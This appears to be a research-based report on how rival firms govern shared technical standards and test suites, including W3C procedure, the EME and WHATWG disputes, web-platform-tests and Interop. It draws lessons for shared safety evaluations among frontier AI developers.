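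Researchers studied 121 information technology standards and 21 consortia that had contributed technical work to some of them. For each standard, they counted each firm's patents in the relevant technical fields and calculated the correlation between every two firms' counts. In their example, one firm has 100, 20 and 200 patents in three fields and another has 200, 100 and 300. The second firm is larger, but both concentrate on the same fields, so the correlation is almost 1. If one firm instead has 70, 500 and 100 patents and the other has 100, 100 and 600, they specialise in different fields and the correlation is −0.44.

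Baron and Pohlmann found an average correlation of 0.78 between the patents of firms in the same consortium, compared with 0.60 for other pairs working on the same standard. They counted only patents filed at least a year before the standard came out, to reduce the chance that membership itself had made the firms more alike. Firms that specialised in something the others did not do were less likely to join. Baron and Pohlmann suggest that rivals join mainly to avoid duplicating research and to settle conflicts early.

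The result fits frontier AI developers, which do similar research and build similar tests. But the study measured technological rivalry, and firms with similar patents may sell to different customers. It also excluded consortia that issue their own standards, including W3C, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

### When competitors support a standard

Firms can join a consortium without helping it succeed. In *Competition–cooperation interplay during multifirm technology coordination*, Ranganathan, Ghosh and Rosenkopf followed 115 firms for 14 years in three subcommittees of INCITS, a US computing standards body. The subcommittees wrote standards for connecting disks and other devices to computers. Each firm had one vote, as at W3C.

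The researchers collected 31,406 emails that the firms' engineers had sent to the subcommittees' mailing lists. They measured a firm's support for the standard by using a program to count positive words such as "excellent" and subtract the number of negative words such as "disagree". They measured how far two firms' technologies overlapped by counting the earlier patents that both firms had cited.

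Overlap alone had no clear effect. It mattered in combination with what the firms sold:

- Firms whose technology overlapped with that of other members were more supportive if they also sold in crowded product markets. The combined effect was 0.24 standard deviations.
- Firms with the same kind of overlap were less supportive if they sold a wide range of complementary products. Here the combined effect was −0.28 standard deviations.

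The researchers' explanation is that a firm in a crowded market gains from a standard that makes the whole market grow. A firm with many products designed to work together already offers customers compatibility, which a standard lets its rivals offer too.

Researchers who looked at 254 ballots found that members agreed more when some firms were much better connected than others through earlier alliances, and when some had much more experience of working in large groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in connections went with a 0.32 standard deviation increase in agreement, and the same increase in the difference in experience went with a 0.47 standard deviation increase. The researchers suggest that well-connected firms can build coalitions and that experienced ones can guide others towards a compromise.

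Both measures are rough. An engineer can object politely, or praise a proposal while blocking it. The agreement measure captured only how concentrated votes were on one answer, so a unanimous no would score as highly as a unanimous yes. Firms with many products also tended to face many competitors, which makes the two effects on support hard to separate, although the results held up in several further checks.

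The results about ballots may be more useful to AI developers than those about products. The gain from a larger market comes from making products work together, which a safety evaluation does not do. But a handful of leading developers, all influential and used to negotiating, resemble the committees that found it hardest to agree.

### The Frontier Model Forum's narrow membership

Frontier AI developers already have a joint body, and it chooses its members quite differently from W3C. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit for work on the most serious risks from advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists what a firm has to show before it can join:

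- It has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It publicly acknowledges that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and it publishes guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
- It has safety reviews that can delay or suspend the deployment of a model.
- It supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- It will take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

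Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one board member from each of the six firms. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If the six firms had contributed all of it equally, each would have paid $500,000, more than six times W3C's top fee.

A small group finds it easier to keep secrets. Suppose that every member holds a copy of some confidential test questions and that each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With n members, the chance of at least one leak is

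1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If the risk is 1% per member per year, an invented figure, the combined risk is about 6% a year for six members and about 97% for a body with W3C's 335 members. Almost any small risk grows quickly across hundreds of organisations. Six firms can also sign detailed confidentiality agreements and get to know each other's staff, which makes it easier to discuss a flaw in an unreleased model. The Forum's members have signed an agreement to share information of this kind.

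The entry rules also keep out people with a stake in the tests. A start-up or university may write excellent evaluations but lack the resources to deploy a frontier model. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might want a test that accounts for how users could remove a model's safeguards. Meta has published such models, so the Forum has not been closed to these developers, but smaller ones would struggle to meet its first criterion.

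The Forum's safety criteria exclude any developer that denies its models pose serious risks, although that developer's models may be the ones that most need testing. The Forum can reasonably refuse to share dangerous information with such a firm. But if Forum members then write the industry's standard tests, the firm and smaller developers that were never eligible can object that their competitors wrote the rules without them. Excluding competitors in this way can also raise problems under competition law.

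A closed group can miss problems that outsiders know about. In W3C's 2001 patent dispute, open-source developers knew about a cost that the companies had little reason to notice. A small company that has to run an expensive evaluation suite, or an open-weight developer that cannot recall a model after release, could bring similar knowledge to work on safety tests.

### What AI developers could promise each other

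W3C's patent commitment stops a company from helping to write a standard and then making it costly for others to use. An AI developer could undermine a shared evaluation by keeping its best tests to itself, failing to run the shared ones, or running them and hiding a bad result. A consortium for safety evaluations might ask its members to promise not to do any of these.

A duty to contribute tests seems the closest equivalent to the patent commitment. A developer that joined a group on biological risks could agree to share every test it has on the subject, except any it named for exclusion within 150 days. However, test questions can lose their value once others have seen them, whereas a patented invention works just as well after it is licensed for free. A developer could also meet the duty by handing over its weakest tests.

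Developers may not need to contribute test questions themselves, because they can pay someone else to write them. A fund supported by the Forum's founders and several philanthropists paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, the non-profit SecureBio's set of 322 questions about problems in virus research.

A duty to run the shared tests would matter more than a patent commitment, but it is harder to enforce. A patent owner only has to refrain from suing, and if it does sue a browser maker, the browser maker can show the commitment to the court. A developer would have to run the tests, and someone would have to check its work, because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists and a test can miss capabilities if the developer makes little effort to elicit them.

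A duty to publish results could borrow more from W3C, especially its timing. Suppose several developers adopt the virology test from the earlier example, in which a score above 40 requires extra safeguards. Each has 150 days to announce any kinds of result it will keep private and explain why. One developer announces nothing, tests a new model two months after the deadline and gets a score of 55, which it must then publish. If developers could decide after seeing their results, they would be tempted to publish only the good ones.

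The promise to report results would also have to apply after a member leaves, as a patent commitment does. Otherwise a developer could test its model, see the score and resign to avoid reporting it. A simple rule would require a departing developer to still report the results for every model it began testing while it was a member.

Some results should stay private because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone who wants to cause harm. For biological evaluations, the Forum has proposed three levels of disclosure, in which results are shared with the public, only with trusted experts, or with nobody outside the firm. A developer could be allowed to move the details of a result to a more restricted level but still be required to tell the public that it ran the test and whether the model crossed the threshold.

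The closest legal equivalent to a patent licence is probably a more modest promise not to train models on the shared questions. Both commit a company only to refrain from something, but a broken promise not to train is harder to detect. A browser maker soon finds out if a patent owner sues it, whereas a developer may never learn that a rival has trained on the test. Even the rival's own staff may not notice if the questions have slipped into a very large training set.

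## Who writes and changes a specification at W3C

W3C members' patent promises cover whatever a specification requires, so companies have reason to care about its exact wording. The rules for writing and changing specifications are in the W3C Process Document, which dates from 1999. Jia (2025), in *2025 Process Document operational*, told members that the current version had taken effect in August 2025 with 23 votes in support, or about one member in fifteen. That was enough because W3C counts members who do not respond as abstaining rather than objecting.

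### From charter to Recommendation

Suppose a browser maker wants to let web pages dim a phone's screen, for example when someone is reading in bed. The table shows how this invented proposal would become a standard. It combines the rules in W3C (2023) with the changes announced in W3C (2025).

| Stage | Who can change the text | Who can block it | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, which sets up a working group | W3C staff, after hearing from members and the public | Anyone, for a time, with a formal objection | Consensus among the members that respond, as judged by staff |
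| Working drafts | Editors, on the group's behalf | Staff, for the first public draft | A group decision; later drafts do not need consensus |
| Wide review | Editors, after the group has discussed the comments | Staff, if too few of the people affected had a chance to comment | A reasoned answer to each comment |
| Candidate Recommendation | Editors, with staff approval for changes of substance | Staff, who must refuse if a formal objection is unresolved | A group decision and staff approval |
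| Proof of working implementations | The group, which may drop features it had marked "at risk" | Browser makers, by not building the feature | Staff are satisfied that independent products work together |
| Member review | Staff, if the members that voted accept the changes | Any member, for a time, with a formal objection | Enough support and no objection left standing |
| Recommendation, the finished standard | The group for small corrections; anything larger needs another member review | Members, by appealing within three weeks | A vote of all members, if 5% of them back the appeal |

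A charter usually begins with a proposal from W3C's staff or member companies, according to Mozilla's *Standards/W3C Charter Development and Review*. It sets the group's scope, what the group has to produce and how long it has, typically six months to two years. If the charter covers only dimming, a company that also wants pages to read the phone's light sensor has to argue for that while the charter is being drafted or seek a change to it later.

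Since 2025, each new charter has gone through a refinement phase before members review it. The phase lasts between 28 days and six months (PPC Land, 2025). Daoust (2025) explained in *Process 2025* that W3C wanted to hear complaints early because a late comment from one member could hold up a charter that everyone else had accepted.

W3C's staff appoint the group's chair, and the chair appoints the editors, who write changes into the specification on the group's behalf. According to a W3C guide, editors have "all the responsibilities of the author but none of the rights". For example, if the group decides that a page may dim the screen to 10% of full brightness, an editor who would prefer 30% still writes 10%.

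Editors still have some power, especially over details that the group never discusses. If nobody asks how quickly the screen should dim and the editor writes "half a second", browsers may well dim it in half a second. Editors have more influence when a group starts by discussing the editor's draft than when it settles the design before anyone writes it down.

W3C defines consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection. In a working group of twelve, seven members in favour and five silent could be consensus, but one member who keeps objecting would prevent it even if the other eleven were in favour. The Process Document sets no percentage for substantial support, so the chair decides whether seven is enough.

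One participant cannot stop the work by objecting, though. Once the chair thinks the group has properly considered an objection, the chair can record a decision despite it and move on. Groups should prefer a proposal that nobody strongly dislikes to one that most people love but a few cannot accept. They should vote on matters of substance only when discussion has failed, and each organisation then has one vote, however many engineers it has sent.

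Outsiders take part through wide review, in which the group has to show that the people a specification affects, including the general public, knew about it and had a real chance to comment. An accessibility reviewer might point out that a page could dim the screen until someone with poor eyesight can't read it. The group has to reply with reasons, but an ordinary reviewer who remains unhappy cannot delay the specification.

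W3C's own specialist reviewers, who check specifications for matters such as accessibility and privacy, have more leverage because they can mark an issue as needing resolution. Under the checklist in W3C's *Organize a Technical Report Transition (2025 Process)*, the specialists themselves have to close such an issue before the specification can pass certain stages.

Once the text is complete, staff can approve it as a Candidate Recommendation, which is a signal to companies to build it and report problems. The group must then show that independent products implement each feature and work together. The general rule doesn't specify how many implementations are needed, but the checklist suggests two per feature, which groups usually demonstrate with shared tests. Staff can waive most of this if they have a compelling reason and explain it to members.

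A browser maker can therefore delay a feature without objecting to it, by not implementing it. If only one major browser can dim the screen, the specification will probably remain a Candidate Recommendation, even if many members support it.

Each member organisation can submit one review of the finished text. Disagreement in this review counts as dissent only if the member files a formal objection. Until 2025 the review happened at a separate stage called Proposed Recommendation, which W3C dropped to reduce paperwork.

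### Formal objections and the Council

Anyone can file a formal objection, including people with no connection to a W3C member. The objector must identify the decision and give reasons, and should suggest a change that would resolve the objection. A specification cannot move to its next stage while an objection is unresolved, so one person can delay a standard, though not stop it permanently.

For most of W3C's history, Tim Berners-Lee made the final decisions as Director. He decided formal objections, chartered groups, appointed their chairs and judged whether W3C had reached consensus, according to a W3C briefing (2016). When W3C prepared to work without a Director, it needed another way to decide objections, one that members would trust. According to W3C's summary of its first trials, it wanted a focus on the good of the web, deep analysis and a lack of bias. Berners-Lee delegated five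 cases to experimental councils, and W3C then wrote the Council into its rules.

An objection now goes through these steps:

1. A member of staff talks to both sides and looks for a compromise. If the objector accepts one, the matter usually ends there.
2. If that fails, the staff member writes a report that sets out both positions and may recommend an outcome.
3. W3C forms a new Council for the case. Its members come from two existing bodies, the Advisory Board, which deals with W3C's rules and policies, and the Technical Architecture Group, which deals with the overall design of the web. Together they have about 20 people, most of whom W3C's members elected.
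4. The potential Council members vote on whether to dismiss anyone whose presence would compromise the decision.
5. The Council looks for a compromise once more. If it finds none, it upholds or overrules the objection, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote.

If no Council has met within 90 days of an objection, the chairs of the two bodies can set one up. A Council that has not decided after another 45 days has to tell members why. An objection can therefore delay a specification for more than four months even if everyone keeps to the timetable. PPC Land describes a shortcut for trivial or repeated objections, in which a staff recommendation takes effect if at least 80% of the potential Council members vote for it and none vote against.

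The objector has to persuade the Council. In its guide to formal objections, W3C warns that "this is bad for privacy" is too vague and that the Council will not do the research for an objector. W3C puts this burden on objectors so that the Council does not end up making all of W3C's decisions. The Council cannot rewrite a specification. If it upholds an objection, it may suggest a solution, but the working group is responsible for finding one.

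W3C lists ten cases under the permanent system. The Council overruled the objections in five and upheld an objection in one, which stopped W3C from declaring a phone-vibration standard obsolete. It used the shortcut in three cases and left one, about a group on advertising technology, to W3C's chief executive.

The list may make objectors' prospects look worse than they are, because it leaves out every objection that staff settled by compromise, and objectors may have got most of what they wanted in those compromises. Five of the ten listed cases were about charters, and only two were about particular technical specifications. W3C's members seem to fight hardest over what a group may work on, which helps to explain the new refinement phase.

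Unlike the Director, the Council is open to conflicts of interest, because many of its members work for companies with a stake in the outcome and nobody has to stand aside automatically. An engineer from a browser maker could help judge an objection to that company's proposal unless the other members vote to dismiss the engineer. The Council publishes its reasons and the names of those who took part, but it keeps their individual positions secret. If members from the same organisation cast identical votes, W3C counts them as one.

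### Encrypted Media Extensions

W3C's most bitter dispute of recent years was over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let a browser play copy-protected video without a separately installed plug-in. Berners-Lee was still Director at the time.

When someone starts a film on Netflix, the page uses EME to pass messages between Netflix's licence server and a decryption module in the browser. The server sends a key, and the module uses it to unlock the film. EME standardises the messages but leaves the module's design to its supplier. As with GENIVI's software, the companies shared the interface and kept the rest proprietary, and the proprietary module caused the trouble.

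The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation and W3C member, filed a formal objection in 2013. It opposed the whole idea of a browser obeying a video company instead of its user, but its most specific worry was legal. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts people from bypassing copy protection, even when they have no intention of copying anything, and many other countries have similar laws. EFF argued that W3C was publishing the standard without safeguards for three groups:

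- Security researchers, who could face a lawsuit for looking for flaws in the decryption module.
- People who adapt video for viewers with disabilities, if the adaptation requires unlocking the film.
- New competitors, who might need to get around the protection to make their own products work with it.

EFF offered to stop opposing EME if W3C's members promised not to use these laws against people doing legitimate work. This covenant would have applied the idea behind W3C's patent commitment to lawsuits over copy protection. In 2016 W3C acknowledged the proposal in *HTML Media Extensions to continue work* but let the group continue without the covenant.

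EME's supporters included Netflix, Microsoft and American film and music trade bodies. They argued that people would watch protected video with or without EME. Plug-ins had a poor security record, and a separate app could collect more information about its user than a web page. With EME, the browser would stand between the viewer and the decryption software. W3C (2017) added that its tests had found no barriers to captions or audio description, and that browser makers were free to leave EME out.

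Berners-Lee agreed with the supporters and approved the standard on 6 July 2017, calling it "a better alternative for users than other platforms" (quoted in InfoQ, 2017). EFF appealed, arguing in its letter that W3C had never asked its members whether they wanted the covenant, so the Director should not have overruled their objections.

The appeal needed support from 5% of W3C's 475 members (LWN, 2017), or 24 organisations, and EFF got it. In a post reproduced in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017), Cory Doctorow, EFF's representative at W3C, called it the first appeal in W3C's history.

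W3C confirmed that 108 members voted for the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Doctorow's figure of 58.4% in favour counts the abstentions. Without them, support was 65%. About three-fifths of the membership did not vote at all.

W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. In its resignation letter, EFF said W3C's leaders and largest corporate members had been committed to the project despite strong discontent among other members, staff and partners. In the passage quoted in LWN's *EME is now a W3C recommendation*, EFF called the result a "legally unauditable attack-surface" in browsers used by billions of people. EFF had been willing to accept the standard in return for the covenant, and it left when it got neither a covenant nor a vote on one.

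By W3C's definition there was no consensus on EME, because dozens of members sustained their objections, but the rules allowed the Director to proceed anyway. Today a Council would decide, and it might well require more discussion of the covenant. If it approved the standard, the same appeal would fail again. W3C has since made appeals harder to win when few members vote, but turnout in 2017 was high enough that a simple majority would decide the appeal even under the new rules.

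Winning at W3C might not have helped EFF much, because Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had already put EME into their browsers and Netflix was using it. EFF's letter realistically describes W3C's contribution as its patent pool, staff and moral authority. Members could have withheld those, but they could not have removed EME from browsers.

### HTML and WHATWG

Browser makers have also got their way when most of W3C was against them. By 2004 W3C had stopped developing HTML and was working on XHTML 2, a stricter language that was incompatible with existing web pages. At a workshop that June, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, so that developers could build applications such as email programs in a web page without breaking existing pages. W3C's staff and members preferred to stay with their plan.

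Apple, Mozilla and Opera responded by founding the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and developing HTML there. XHTML 2 had W3C's approval, but it was of little use without browsers that supported it.

W3C changed course in 2007 and started a new HTML working group, which took WHATWG's draft as its starting point. The plan had drawn many comments, and W3C (2007) promised that the technical discussions would take place in public. It was less clear who would edit the specification. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple asked whether the chairs would choose the editors, as the Process Document allowed, or let the group decide. Connolly (2007), replying for W3C, expected the answer to become clear to everyone, so that "it will matter little what formal process was used". The editors chosen were Ian Hickson of Google, who was already WHATWG's editor, and David Hyatt of Apple.

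W3C and WHATWG disagreed again around 2011, this time over whether HTML should ever be finished. W3C wanted to publish a fixed version, which suited its system of stages and reviews, while WHATWG wanted a "living standard" that its editors could correct whenever someone found a mistake. For several years they published separate versions of HTML with small differences, and browser engineers mostly worked from WHATWG's.

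On 28 May 2019, W3C gave up its competing versions of HTML and the DOM, the interface through which a program reads and changes a web page. Under an agreement with W3C, WHATWG writes both. W3C's working group helps its members report problems to WHATWG and can submit snapshots of the text for W3C's own review. W3C endorsed its first snapshot of HTML under this arrangement in January 2021.

WHATWG gives its editors much more authority than W3C does. Anyone can suggest a change on a public website without paying a fee, and an editor decides, without a vote, whether to accept it. But a new feature needs tests, support from at least two companies that make browser engines, and no strong objection from any other such company.

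Before the screen-dimming proposal could enter a WHATWG standard, Google and Mozilla might have to want it and Apple would have to be at least indifferent. At W3C, a group could write the whole specification and only then discover that nobody was going to build it. WHATWG's rule prevents that wasted work, but it also keeps out any feature that no browser maker supports, even if many website owners want it.

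Van Kesteren (2011), who has edited several WHATWG standards, defends this kind of editing in a blog post. Van Kesteren admits that others could reasonably disagree with an editor's judgement, and claims no accountability "beyond implementers and my employer". The post's argument is that someone has to decide when the evidence is unclear, and one person does it more efficiently than a committee. In van Kesteren's view, W3C also decides by fiat but needs a "complicated mess of people" to do it.

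Since 2017, WHATWG editors have answered to a steering group with one representative each from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The group appoints editors and handles disputes, but leaves everyday technical decisions to them. Someone who thinks an editor has favoured the browser makers can therefore appeal only to the browser makers. At W3C, the same person could file a formal objection, and the Council that heard it would include people from universities, publishers and other kinds of companies.

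Opera helped found WHATWG but has no seat on the steering group. In 2013 it replaced its own browser engine with Google's, which left it with much less to say about how browsers should read HTML. Microsoft later made the same switch but kept its seat, so not every company with a seat has its own engine.

A data specification for cars has also moved from W3C to COVESA, with much less conflict. W3C's automotive group wrote the Vehicle Information Service Specification, which lets an application request information such as speed from a car. COVESA, whose members include the carmakers and suppliers that have to build the software, now maintains the specification and has developed a third version. It already maintained the catalogue of data names that the specification uses.

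### Cooperation and refusal

In all these cases, the firms that had to implement the specification in their products ended up controlling its text, or at least control went where they wanted it to. W3C's members can approve a specification, but they cannot make Apple put it into Safari. Nottingham (2026) points out in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* that large companies still "don't have free rein", because competitors, technical experts, civil society groups and sometimes governments examine what they propose. He is responding to the common complaint that some large company has too much power over these standards.

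That scrutiny works better against a company that wants to add something than against one that wants to do nothing. *The Power of ‘No’ in Internet Standards*, Gustafson's short response to the article, argues that power on the web lies in whether the big players choose to take part, implement and ship. Delay or lack of interest can matter as much as formal opposition. Although W3C has a detailed procedure for handling objections, it has none for when companies lose interest.

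Nottingham nevertheless thinks that web standards work is more collaborative than its critics suppose. In his earlier article he describes the standards bodies more as communities than as gatherings of competitors. People who have worked together for years know each other's views and where they won't compromise. They notice when someone tries to steer a standard to benefit one company, and they disapprove. He also says that the growing number of reviews for matters such as security and privacy makes it harder for a company to push something through on its own.

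His counterexample is the fight over Web Services in the 2000s. He says corporate interests brought that effort in from outside, so the people involved did not share the habits of those who had built the web.

The history of HTML fits Nottingham's account fairly well. Apple, Mozilla and Opera were rivals, but they cooperated closely enough to write a standard without W3C, the body that was supposed to produce it. Their cooperation also allowed them to ignore everyone else at W3C. If a single browser maker had walked out alone in 2004, few websites would have used its version of HTML.

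Nottingham writes that if three makers of network routers work well together, they will probably produce something that works well for makers of network routers. People harmed by the standard may arrive later and have to argue against an established, if small, consensus. He mentions that many people are still bitter about how W3C settled the dispute over copy protection. Outsiders who wanted to change a safety test that a few AI developers had already agreed on could face the same difficulty.

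## How browser makers maintain a shared test suite

Web-platform-tests (WPT) is the main shared test suite for W3C's specifications. It is public, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla write and run it together. It is the closest existing counterpart to an evaluation suite shared by rival AI developers.

*WPT*, a history of the shared test suite (Sender, 2024), counted 56,552 tests, made up of 1.8 million smaller checks. Engineers from the four browser makers maintain the tests with staff from W3C and two web technology consultancies, Bocoup and Igalia. The suite covers most of what a browser does, apart from the JavaScript language and a graphics system called WebGL, which have their own test suites.

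WPT has no membership fee, no company behind it and no contract between the participants. Its three-clause BSD licence lets anyone copy and change the tests. Participating companies mostly contribute their engineers' time, though some have also paid for particular jobs. Google hired Bocoup to run the tests regularly and publish the results, and Microsoft hired it to automate tests that people had run by hand.

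### Why rivals merged their tests

In 2010, web developers often wrote several versions of the same code to make a page work in every browser. Browser makers had their own test suites, and W3C's working groups kept theirs in scattered places. Some of W3C's tests had no licence, and others relied on software that no longer worked. The groups often wrote tests only to prove that two products implemented a specification and then never touched them again.

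Opera had a particular reason to want a common test suite because few web developers checked their pages in its small browser. It therefore sometimes changed the browser's behaviour to match Microsoft's Internet Explorer, while Internet Explorer was changing to match other browsers. W3C wanted to finish a stable version of HTML by September 2014 but could not easily prove that browsers agreed on it.

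W3C staff began converting the scattered tests to a common format, using a small program that an Opera engineer had written to avoid repeating the same code in every test. The largest collection, for CSS, took two years to convert and joined the suite, WPT, in early 2017. WPT then became a project independent of W3C, but W3C still directs its groups to use it. For example, under W3C's *DRAFT WebExtensions Working Group Charter* (2026), every change to a feature that browsers already support should come with a test.

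### From one company's test to everyone's

Suppose that Google is adding the screen-dimming feature from the earlier example to Chrome. A test for it would reach the other browser makers as follows:

1. A Google engineer writes the code for dimming and, beside it, a test. The test is a small web page that asks for 10% brightness and checks whether the browser has set it.
2. The engineer saves the test in a folder of Chrome's code that mirrors the shared suite. Chromium's *web-platform-tests*, the documentation for the open-source project behind Chrome, describes a two-way process that exports changes in this folder and imports everyone else's.
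3. Mozilla and Apple import the test into their own code. Firefox and Safari fail it, because they cannot dim the screen yet.
4. Automated machines run the suite every couple of hours and publish the results. Anyone can look up the dimming test and see that Chrome passes and the others fail.
5. A Mozilla engineer who later builds the feature already has a test for it. If the engineer notices a missing case, such as a page that asks for −5% brightness, a test for that case travels back to Google in the same way.

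Google's engineer needed a test anyway, so sharing it takes little extra work. Google also benefits if Firefox and Safari pass the test, because more websites will then use the feature.

People outside these companies can also submit tests. According to the web-platform-tests documentation, each folder has a list of people who get a notification when someone proposes a change to its tests, and anyone can join the list. Reviewers then read the test, and a program checks it for common mistakes, all of which the author must fix before reviewers will accept the test.

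### Disputed tests and unclear specifications

A browser engineer may think a test is wrong rather than the browser. Kardell and Meyer, who work for Igalia, explained in a podcast that such disputes sometimes go back to the working group that wrote the specification. The group may reply that the test is correct, or agree with the engineer and have the test changed.

Suppose the specification doesn't set how quickly the screen should dim. Chrome takes half a second, so Google's engineer writes a test that fails any browser that takes longer. Firefox takes a full second and fails. The working group can add the half-second limit to the specification, or leave the speed open and have the test changed so that both browsers pass. Either way, the companies decide what a browser should do before they argue about which browsers have failed.

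CSS Anchor Positioning attaches one part of a page to another, such as a help message to a button. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 a browser could score well on the feature's tests and still behave differently from its rivals. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the specification, which usually happens when someone writes a test to match a particular browser. Mozilla reported the problems to the groups responsible, and they clarified the specifications and improved the tests. The work delayed the feature in Firefox.

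Engineers who write tests alongside their own code can unintentionally turn a quirk of one browser into a requirement for all of them, because whoever builds a feature first is likely to write most of its tests. Rival browser makers have a good reason to look for such errors, since a wrong test lowers their scores or makes them copy someone else's mistake.

Someone who wants to change the rules for running the suite publishes a request for comments, and if the participants cannot agree, a core team decides. The original team, formed in January 2019, had eight members, including one each from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. New members join by invitation.

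### How the Interop project chooses its work

No browser passes all of the Web Platform Tests, and engineers cannot tell from the results alone which of the thousands of failures to fix first. Since 2021, participants in a joint project now named Interop have chosen a set of features each year and worked on them at the same time. In 2026 the participants were Apple, Google, Igalia, Microsoft and Mozilla.

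Anyone can propose a feature. The call for Interop 2027 proposals ran from 3 to 23 September 2026, and Microsoft's *Calling for Interop 2027 proposals* (2026) expected the final list in early February. WebKit's *Submit your ideas for Interop 2027* (2026) says a feature must have a mature standard and be testable. People with ideas for new features have to take them to a standards body first.

The Interop Project's *Interop 2024 Process* describes how the organisations, six at the time, would choose among the proposals:

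1. They remove proposals that fail the basic criteria, if they can quickly agree on which ones.
2. Each organisation nominates up to 40 of the rest, and any proposal without a nomination drops out.
3. Each organisation ranks the remaining proposals and may object to any of them.
4. They discuss the ranked list and agree on as many proposals as they have the engineers to complete.

The ranking uses a points system. If there are X proposals, an organisation's Yth choice gets X + 1 − Y points. With 20 proposals, a first choice gets 20 points, a fifth choice 16 and an unranked proposal none.

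An objection from one of the six organisations would remove a proposal even if the other five had all ranked it first, giving it 100 of a possible 120 points. The objector did not have to give a reason, and the team kept every organisation's position confidential. At W3C, by contrast, anyone who files a formal objection has to explain it.

The participants have since changed parts of the procedure. A draft for 2025 relied less on points and more on repeated discussion, with quick decisions on proposals that most organisations strongly wanted or did not want. But a single browser maker can still effectively block a proposal. web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027* (2026), Google's guidance, tells people to check before submitting that no browser maker has an outstanding objection.

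For 2026 the group received more than 150 proposals and combined 33 of them into 20 focus areas, the features whose tests count towards the score. It also chose four subjects to investigate, mostly because they lacked good tests. One was how browsers behave on phones, where engineers are still working out how to automate tests of actions such as turning the screen sideways.

Staffing also limits the list. Kardell and Meyer point out that browser teams get only a tiny share of their companies' revenue, so they cannot simply hire more engineers. They add that the one specialist on a feature may be on leave. Mozilla said the 2026 list required more work from it than from the other browser makers.

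### How the scores work

Interop publishes a score for each browser, based on the tests it passes in the chosen areas, and a combined score that counts only the tests every browser passes. Suppose two browsers each pass 80 of 100 tests. The combined score is 80 if both fail the same 20 tests, but if they fail different tests it is 60, and web developers have twice as many features to avoid.

Each focus area seems to count equally, however many tests it has. WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026* notes that four areas make up 20% of the 2026 score, as they would if 20 areas were weighted equally. If the weights are equal, one failure lowers the score much more in an area with 10 tests than in an area with 1,000.

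WebKit's *Interop 2025* reports that the combined score rose from 29% to 97% during the project, and that the experimental version of each of the four browsers reached 99%. Mozilla gives slightly lower figures, 25% and 95%, perhaps because it took them at a different time or from different browser versions.

WebKit's figures, including a combined score of 97%, suggest that the browsers had few failures in common by the end. If all four had failed the same 1% of tests, the combined score would have been 99%. Chrome and Edge use the same engine and probably fail many of the same tests, so the score would be 97% if Firefox, Safari and that shared engine each failed a different 1%.

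Interop 2026 started with a new list of features and a lower score. According to Igalia's *Tell the Interop team what web features you want to see* (2026), the combined score had risen from 39% to 89% by late August. On 3 September, Chrome and Edge scored 98, Firefox 96 and Safari 92.

These gains are impressive, but every participant had agreed to work on these features, so the gains do not show that a shared test can make a company do something it opposes. The companies might also have fixed some of the features without Interop, although perhaps not all in the same year.

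The combined score was a response to concerns about public rankings. In 2017 the participants wanted to publish test results, but they remembered the Acid tests, an earlier series of test pages that had led browser makers to compete over shallow checks of features. If the press ranked browsers by tests passed, each company might contribute only tests that its own browser already passed. Sender suggested measuring how well the browsers agreed instead, so that no browser would rank last. Google paid for the first version of the system.

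Interop now publishes individual scores too, and companies advertise them. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's claim that Safari made the largest jump of any browser in 2025, from 43 to 99. Apple also said it had argued for areas that would require a lot of work on its own engine. If so, Apple chose areas where it would start with a low score, the opposite of what participants had feared in 2017.

Chrome often starts ahead because Google tends to build new features first. Microsoft (2026), whose Edge browser benefits from this, says many of the 2025 features first appeared in Chromium. But Google doesn't always lead. Kardell and Meyer mention a feature that lets a page change its appearance when a video is playing. Firefox and Safari each scored about 67% on it when Chrome and Edge scored zero.

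### The complaints about secret vetoes

In *Interop 2025 must drop secret vetos*, the campaign group Open Web Advocacy objects to both the vetoes and the secrecy. It argues that a browser maker can quietly remove a feature it finds too difficult or that doesn't suit its corporate goals. The group wants the project to publish each vote and veto with the company's name and the reasons for rejecting a feature. It also complains that people may think the scores cover phones, when the project tests only desktop browsers.

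JPEG XL, a format that makes image files smaller, has caused the most anger. The proposal to include it in Interop 2024 received nearly 700 votes of approval on the project's public page, far more than any other, but the team turned it down for lack of consensus. Schweinepriester (2024) proposed it again for 2025 in *JPEG XL image format*, and one developer wrote below the request that "this year we must demand an explanation". The team rejected it with a standard message about receiving too many proposals.

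Developers suspected Google, whose Chrome team had said that JPEG XL offered too little improvement over existing formats, of blocking the proposal. Another Google team was helping to develop JPEG XL and offered to write the code that browsers would need. Mozilla worried instead that attackers might find flaws in the existing software, which had more than 100,000 lines of code. The votes were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether either company had blocked the proposal.

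The participants have defended the veto more than the secrecy. W3C's *Interop 2023 TPAC breakout*, a presentation about the project, explains that Interop is not a way to force browser makers to work on things they oppose. In the JPEG XL discussion, one commenter said that approving a feature would achieve nothing if a browser maker did not intend to build it. This is a reasonable defence of the veto, but a company could refuse just as effectively in public.

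Some participants want more openness. In the debate over the Interop Project's *2025 proposal selection process*, Microsoft argued that Interop should work in public, as standards groups do, and Google said it would rather publish its own positions. They were told that rankings and selection would stay confidential, as in the previous year, though companies could comment publicly on any technology. The person who wrote the draft was willing to discuss letting companies name the proposals they supported. In February 2026 Microsoft was still promising to push for "fewer behind-closed-doors blockers".

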